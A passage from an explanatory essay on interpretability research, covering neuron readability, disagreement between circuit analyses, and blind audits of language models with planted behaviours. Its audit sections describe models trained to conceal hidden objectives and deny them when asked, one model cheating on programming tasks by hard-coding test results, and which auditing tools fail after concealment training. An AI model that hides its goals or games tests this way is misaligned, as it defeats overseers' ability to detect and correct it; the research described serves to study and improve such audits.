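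Cammarata's evidence from image models is stronger than the headline percentage alone suggests. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were readable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of them easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smallest had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of room, the smallest should have been the most jumbled.

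Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, 2026). He thinks the essay's standard for deciding that a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one.

The percentage depends on the standard, as Cammarata says in a footnote. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three depends on how strong a response must be to count. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to explain neurons and splits each neuron's activity into separate clusters of meaning. One neuron might have a cluster for causation and another for prepositions, which a stricter judge could count as two jobs.

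*I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The sample is large enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. At that rate, about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons would still lack one main meaning.

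### What later tests of neurons add

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The researchers studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and shifted the question to what other parts of the network make a neuron fire and what later parts do with its output. They grouped these uses into "modes" and found that most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings.

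They also tested whether short written descriptions of neurons predict anything, which is a better standard than whether a description sounds right. The paper reports four main results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.
- A language model that had read a neuron's description could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
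- When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted values predicted from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- Descriptions allowed them to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most persuasive because it tests a description against the neuron's effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. The 95 per cent figure is easier to achieve than it sounds, since random text rarely resembles what makes a specialised neuron fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the passages where it fires and 5 per cent of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire in fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

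The first result is an average, so the same 2.9 per cent rise would appear if the loss nearly quadrupled on one passage in 100 and stayed the same on the others. Such rare passages are what a safety inspector cares about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a related objection, that results of this kind depend on the texts used, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

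Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellows programme, offer independent support using a different definition. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire, and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if judged by those inputs but only one if judged by its output, because it adds "John" both times. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

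The same study found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So even when individual neurons are readable, an analyst usually has to examine many of them. Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that descriptions of individual neurons may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks, and neither neuron's description would show this.

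Readable neurons would make the hospital's search faster. An analyst could scan the descriptions for "short, hurried text", find a few neurons and test them by ablation the same afternoon. Even if the scan found nothing, the model could still respond to length through a combination of neurons whose descriptions don't mention it, or through weak activations that the descriptions leave out. The analyst would still have to test the model on a long note about a heart attack.

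## Whether different analysts find the same mechanism

Suppose the hospital asks two analysts why the triage model labelled the man with the aching jaw "urgent". Both trace a circuit and check their work, but one concludes that the length of the note determined the label and the other that the symptoms did. One of them may have made a mistake, or both explanations could pass every test that researchers normally apply.

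A mechanism is identifiable if exactly one explanation of it meets a fixed set of criteria. The term comes from statistics. A model's training history is not identifiable from its weights. Its mechanism might be easier to identify, since an analyst can run the finished model on any input and change any activation.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. They counted two explanations as rivals only if both explained the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but disagreed about the algorithm or which neurons carried it out.

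One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned "exclusive or", which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- Location first: they looked for circuits that still gave every right answer when run alone, then for ways to read each neuron as a logical step. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each.
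- Algorithm first: they took two ways of calculating the answer and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each placement by activation patching between runs on different inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The paper's appendix lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another network of the same size, which show how the ambiguity arises. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer, P and Q. P's activity falls into three ranges, so an analyst who wants to read it as a 0 or a 1 has to choose where to divide them.

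| Inputs | Activity of P | Reading if the cut is at −0.003 | Reading if the cut is at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is 1 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | Between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning of a 1 | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

Q follows the same pattern, with cuts at 0.230 and 0.693. One analyst can read P as "not both" and Q as "neither", and a second can read them the other way round. Both then say the output is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. They have identical recordings and make identical predictions for all four inputs, but they disagree about what each neuron computes.

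The stricter test, which swaps activity between runs, narrowed the choice. In the full network, every placement that passed assigned "both" or its opposite to Q and never to P, which favours the second analyst. But the step "at least one input is 1" could still be in either P or a third neuron outside the circuit. Four formulas passed in all, with 12 placements between them. Some of these differences are only in wording. "Not both, and at least one" and "it is false that both or neither" mean the same thing, and the two formulas use the same neurons.

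As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the location-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one placement. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so a model that has to use the same neurons for many tasks may also have fewer. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large language models, though they think anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

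### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using the most common test case in this research. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

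Researchers found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of their combined total. When the researchers repeated the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Counting only those connections exaggerates the disagreement between searches, because a connection with an 80 per cent chance of being kept in each search would appear in all 20 only about once in 100 cases.

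Chen and colleagues argue that the rival circuits all operate when the model runs normally, rather than serving as backups that take over after damage. Their results leave some doubt about this. When they removed one of the two circuits from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though about 93 per cent of the other circuit's connections were still in place. Either the few connections the circuits share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the remaining circuit. In both cases, a circuit that works alone does not necessarily work independently inside the full model.

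### What a supplier would tell a regulator

Disagreement about a circuit has legal consequences if a company uses that circuit to explain its product. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, so a provider might meet these duties in other ways. But a provider that files a circuit implicitly claims that a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion.

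Mahale tested this claim on GPT-2 small, using the same task of choosing between two names. Analysts make many choices when they search for a circuit, such as how to score each connection, what to put in place of a connection they remove and how to measure success. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 of the planned 18,480 combinations. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file, such as that the behaviour depends mainly on many components in early layers.

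The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements:

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ the number that led to statement $c$. If five of ten analysts say "early layers", four say "late layers" and one says "middle layers", then $F$ is 1 − (20 + 12 + 0)/90, or about 64 per cent.

In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections. The most common finding, in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour was in early layers and spread over many components. The next most common, in 28.5 per cent, was that it was in late layers and in few components.

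Mahale proposes a rule for such filings, under which the provider lists all the defensible ways to do the analysis, runs them and reports what share support the statement. Even the most lenient version of the rule requires 80 per cent, about twice the share that supported the most common statement. Agreeing on one choice in advance would not be enough, because fixing the most influential one, the measure of success, still left a flip rate of 59.4 per cent.

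### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. Some combinations of settings kept 10 connections and others kept 10,000, and large circuits tend to look different from small ones regardless of where the behaviour is located. Mahale therefore removed size from the statements, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits only with others of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. This is the fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour takes place, but it is still too high for a document meant to settle the matter.

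For comparison, Mahale drew connections at random to make circuits of the same sizes, and their flip rate was 38.2 per cent. The discovered circuits were more stable than these random ones, so the search was finding something about the model. The advantage is modest, though, and depends on size. For circuits of 10 connections, using the fuller statement that includes size, the flip rates were 45 per cent for discovered circuits and 73 per cent for random ones. From 1,000 connections upwards, random circuits touch every part of the model and always lead to the same statement, so they are perfectly stable but uninformative.

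Many of the circuits also barely did the task. A third of the 7,561 had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51 per cent of the time, close to the rate for guessing between two names. A careful analyst would probably have rejected most of these. The study therefore shows what the published settings produce when applied mechanically, and it may overstate the disagreement among analysts who discard circuits that don't work.

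For a patient, which part of the note mattered is also more important than whether the cause lies in early or late layers. Mahale's program also produced statements for affected people, based on the part of the input that the model relied on. Even in their coarsest form, with only two possible statements, 39.5 per cent of pairs differed. That is closer to the disagreement between the hospital's two analysts.

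The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on a second model, but had not done so when the paper came out. A larger model has more components for analysts to disagree about, but it might also perform the task in a more orderly way, so it is hard to guess whether analysts would agree more or less.

### How many neurons an answer needs

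The same question applies to claims about small groups of neurons. In Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, the model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When his team removed a group of 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons would work equally well.

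Yavuz used smaller models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and up to 11 two-step questions for each. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires a model to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the values they take when the model answers only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

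Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The whole group was rarely necessary. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the intermediate one. Separate alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the less confident cases involved different questions from the more confident ones.

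Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons change the answer, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The effects in Yavuz's experiment roughly added up this way. Whether a group looks unique can therefore depend on both how the model computes its answer and how close it was to changing that answer. Analysts may be especially likely to find several explanations for borderline patients, where the hospital most needs an explanation.

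Yavuz's other experiment shows a weakness in the usual control, which is to zero random neurons for comparison. In a small Qwen model that chose between two possible capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activity for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An analyst of the triage model could similarly zero neurons that support every label equally and wrongly conclude that they carried the answer.

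This paper also has a single author, and its models have at most 1.7 billion weights. Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 chosen neurons, so others may exist elsewhere in the models.

### One redundant mechanism or several

Two analysts who report different circuits may each be describing part of the same redundant mechanism. This can happen when a network does the same job in several overlapping ways, so finding many circuits does not prove that a model has many mechanisms.

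In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case that circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. They gave five Pythia language models a list of words, then repeated the start of the list, and the models had to copy the next word from it. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits with a single method. Circuits for rare and common words overlapped by 37 to 76 per cent on average, depending on the model. Yet connections that appeared only in one frequency group's circuits improved performance on the other groups almost as much as on that group. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

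They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after a different cue. In the tests, the circuits for these two rules differed in function as well as structure.

When researchers in *CircuitSteer* (2026) repeated their search with new example texts, the two circuits shared 58 to 77 per cent of their connections, but steering the model with either circuit had nearly the same effect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 80 to 100 per cent when only the random seed and the example texts changed. Two analysts who use the same tool with the same settings will therefore often find similar circuits. They could still share the tool's mistakes, since according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many popular methods produce plausible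 explanations even for networks with random weights.

Mahale rejects the redundancy reply for the GPT-2 circuits. If they all described one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but Cohen's kappa between them was 0.015, barely above the 0 expected by chance. Low agreement is unsurprising for the many tiny circuits whose accuracy was close to chance, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time.

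The low kappa is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it looks. Cutting a circuit out of a model damages the circuit, and two circuits with the same core could fail on different prompts if they lost different minor parts. The low kappa does show that the circuits aren't interchangeable as explanations of individual answers, which are the explanations a patient would want. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from common words were right on 72 per cent of the rare-word prompts, whereas circuits from rare words were right on 92 per cent of the common-word prompts. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed it, and two independent analysts are more likely to differ in method.

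Redundancy affects how analysts should test a claim. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 where removing any one from the full model caused almost no loss, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several causes are each sufficient, because preferring simpler explanations won't separate them.

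Suppose the hospital's triage model labels a case "urgent" if either the symptoms or the shortness of the note points that way, and both do for the man with the aching jaw. One analyst keeps only the symptom route, another keeps only the length route, and both find that the label stays the same. Disabling either route in the full model doesn't change the label, but disabling both changes it to "routine". Each analyst has found a sufficient cause and missed the other. Either route accounts for this man's label, but for a patient with the same symptoms and a long note, only the symptom route would produce that label.

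## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

When two analysts disagree about why a triage model labelled a case "urgent", nobody can check their answers, because nobody knows the real reason. In a blind audit, one team plants a fault in a model and investigators look for it without being told what it is, so the team can check their findings against the fault it planted.

Knowing which behaviour was planted matters most for measuring what investigators miss. If they report faults in an ordinary model, other people can check those faults but can't count the ones the investigators overlooked, so nobody knows what share of the faults the inspection finds. A fair test also needs harmless models, because without them an investigator could get a perfect score by accusing every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in its audit.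 In the first phase, the investigators classified only one of five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the first large audit of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was sycophancy towards reward models, the models that score answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it.

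Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques the teams used. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, describe audits of this type as combining behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders. So the result can't be credited to inspecting the network's internals alone. Access to training data can make a large difference. If a developer plants a behaviour by training on documents that describe it, anyone who can search those documents may find the behaviour without examining the model. A hospital that receives only the weights has no documents to search.

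Four teams is also a very small sample. With three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams examined the same model, so the audit tested whether they could find only one fault.

People cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built a language-model agent to investigate. The agent had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and it uncovered a hidden goal in a challenge that human teams had taken earlier.

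*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to measure false alarms well, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

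### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted enough models to compare tools properly. Starting from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, they planted 14 behaviours. Some appear in almost every conversation, such as flattering the user. Others need a particular subject, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

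- With demonstrations, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- With documents, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour.

Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit pointless. The researchers therefore used an automated system to extract these confessions, then trained the models not to give them. The milder version of this training used only rewritten answers that revealed nothing. The stronger version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

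The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

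| Extra help for the investigator | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

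Text completion makes the model continue plain text outside any chat. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The investigator gained nothing from using these three black-box tools unaided. They helped when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all and returned the results, which the researchers call scaffolding.

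White-box tools helped the investigator in some cases. When behaviours were planted with documents and the models were given the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When behaviours were planted with demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. After the tougher concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

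Success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest combination (documents and milder concealment) and 22.2 per cent on the hardest (demonstrations and KTO). On the hardest combination, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A single score can mislead, as the results for text completion show. With generated prompts, the tool found more than 80 per cent of the behaviours planted through documents, whichever concealment training followed. A model trained on 40,000 documents tends to write similar ones when asked to continue a document. The tool therefore works partly because the prompt format matches the planting method, and a developer who didn't know how a fault had arisen couldn't count on that match. The investigator never saw the 40,000 training documents,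 though searching them would have given it the answer.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping an investigator find the planted behaviour. One group of models expressed scepticism about laws that regulate AI. In the easiest version, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 when it used prefilling with generated prompts.

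Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder's features pointed to a directly relevant clue, the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the right hypothesis is hard to think of, though fairly easy to check. An analyst who sees a feature for "brief text" in the triage model, for example, still has to think of testing long notes about heart attacks.

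Tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its effort on those. A more capable investigator might waste less effort, so the percentages depend on the agent as well as the tools.

The test was easy in other ways too. The investigator knew that each model had something planted in it, whereas an analyst at the hospital would have to decide whether there was anything to find. The investigator could also make ten guesses. Since the collection contains no harmless models, the results don't show how often the investigator would report a fault that nobody had planted.

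### Asking the model instead

If a model will describe its own rule when asked, an investigator who finds the rule with a white-box tool has learned nothing extra from the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and designed 720 small models to remove it.

Each model reads ten facts, for instance about a car someone might buy, and answers yes or no. Each is a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, that the researchers trained to follow a hidden rule using one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

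The investigator saw ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on the same cases. It then wrote a rule, and a second language model applied that rule to the other 90 cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that the rule predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
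| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it explained nothing or misled the investigator, only gradients and a related method, relevance patching, helped, by about 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the score for "yes" compared with "no".

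Zhong and colleagues also compared the scores that each tool gave to the facts in the car models. With the logit lens, the identity of the fact explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores, and whether it belonged to the hidden rule explained only another 2 per cent. With relevance patching, membership of the rule explained 56 per cent. In the triage model, a tool with the logit lens's weakness would list "chest pain" whenever a note mentions it, whether or not the label depends on it.

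They proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the cases already seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If an ideal investigator uses the evidence as well as possible, the gain in accuracy from $W$ satisfies

$$0\le \text{Acc}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the answer beyond everything else the investigator has, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the tool only repeats what the explanation already revealed, $I$ is zero and so is the gain. A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit per case. The bound applies to an ideal investigator. A real one may gain more, because a tool can draw attention to a pattern that was already visible in the cases.

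None of the tools worked well on complicated rules. When the rule used four facts, every method in the main comparison correctly predicted between 57 and 61 per cent of answers. The researchers then had an AI agent try to improve the investigator, but after 78 attempts over about 25 hours, the investigator scored only a percentage point or two higher than relevance patching.

Unlike the investigators, however, a hospital can choose its own cases. A doctor who suspects that the length of a case description affects the label can write short and long versions of the same case and compare their labels, without access to the weights.

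### Why narrow training is easy to read

White-box tools have done much better in other audits, and part of the reason seems to be how researchers make the models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions. Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the average difference for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes decoded into words such as "culinary". When the researchers scaled up the difference, added it to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake recipes.

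An agent with these traces, which could ask the models five questions, identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. The best agent without the traces managed 39 per cent with fifty questions. For details, such as which false facts a model had learned, the figures were 30 per cent with the traces and 1 per cent without them.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned models' activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. The models then predicted the fine-tuning texts less accurately. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary text more accurately, so the trace had been making them worse at it.

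Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, even with only one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones. One model also learned the false facts less firmly. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Fine-tuning on a realistic specialist field fell somewhere in between.

The triage model's 20,000 notes are probably narrow enough to leave a trace. But the trace would reflect what all the notes have in common, so an analyst might decode it as "patient", "symptoms" and "triage", which she already knows. The link between short notes and the label "urgent" isn't constant across the data, and nothing in this experiment suggests that the average would reveal it.

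Wu and Che built a tool that separates the features specific to a new model from those it shares with a panel of known models. It ranked the planted objective first in all six of their tests. They planted each objective narrowly, using a small LoRA add-on, and the objectives included advertising an invented dessert brand and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. These subjects stand out sharply from ordinary text, so the perfect score should be interpreted cautiously.

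### One behaviour, many ways to plant it

A comparison between planting methods is unfair if one produces a stronger behaviour, because a habit that appears in most answers is easier to find than one that appears in few. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in two small models with about a billion weights each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the training so that the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often when the subject came up, nearly all within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

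The researchers used seven training methods. Six added the quirk after the model's normal training, using demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh was more realistic. OLMo 2 is fully open, so they could repeat its original training on preference pairs and alter some of those pairs to favour the quirk.

This produced 61 models. They then trained 96 more by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from answers written by a "teacher" model with the quirk. They used students and teachers from different model families to avoid subliminal transfer, which can occur when two models share starting weights.

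The next table shows how often an investigator could name the quirk from an activation oracle's answers.

| How the model got the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered pairs in the original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
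| Distillation from teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Models that behaved alike on the relevant prompts varied widely in how easy they were to read. The realistic method gave the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and for steering in essentially every comparison, though the logit lens did better on one model made this way. Distilled models were also usually hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data for planting quirks have an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model. A distilled model learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers, so it may pick up the quirk without the mark. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

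No simple rule predicted how hard a quirk would be to read. In eight comparisons using oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to read twice, easier twice and about the same four times. This effect is less clear than the one Minder and colleagues found, perhaps because the quirks in the new study stayed equally strong. The ranking of training methods changed between quirks and between the two model families. Even using a language model to rewrite the training examples for the submarine quirk made it harder to read, although the behaviour was just as strong.

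The researchers trained the cake models with the data shuffled into three different orders and got similar readability scores each time. They could do this for only one quirk, and that quirk was hard to read in every order, so any effect of the order would have been difficult to detect. They also shuffled the data without moving large blocks of training.

All the best results came from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. The tools generally did worse without that earlier version, which a hospital may not have.

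The study used tiny models with harmless quirks, and larger ones might behave differently. It is still the clearest evidence that two models can show the same behaviour equally often while one is several times as easy to interpret as the other.

### Models that training has damaged

Planting a behaviour can harm the rest of the model, which may distort an audit. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the yes-or-no models that Zhong and colleagues had built. The models' scores on a test of general conversation had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Some gave no reasoning when asked, because they had learned to answer with a single word.

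Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by training on preference pairs, which did less damage to the models' general abilities. They ran nine tools on both the original models and the new ones. With the logit lens, the rules had become easier to find in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. That tool's poor result in the original test may therefore be partly due to damage to the models.

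They found the same pattern in 19 of the quirk models. The better a model did on a general knowledge test, the more the logit lens revealed about its quirk, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed exactly). This suggests that less damaged models are easier to read, whereas in the previous study the most realistic training made quirks harder to read. Both findings can be true, because the correlation is for the logit lens, while the realistic models were hardest to read with oracles and steering. But we can't predict whether a tool's score will rise or fall just from knowing that a planted behaviour is "realistic".

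The researchers then built a medical test that is closer to the triage model than anything else in this field. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases, favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They trained it only on answers, without reasoning, so it acquired a learned intuition in the plainest sense. An automated auditor then examined 163 versions of the model, with and without white-box tools.

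The auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. All the white-box tools improved its results on race, but steering worsened them on age. Without these tools, the auditor's success correlated closely with how often a model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age when asked to reason aloud (a rank correlation of 0.79).

Damage was related to readability here too, but the direction differed between the two biases. Among models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability (correlation −0.40). An auditor therefore can't correct a tool's score on damaged models by adding a fixed amount.

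Wang and colleagues describe these links as correlational. Many of the 163 versions were also made by the same method with slightly different settings, so they provide less evidence than 163 independent versions would.

Some of the damage is easy to undo. The researchers took a weighted average of the weights before and after planting:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

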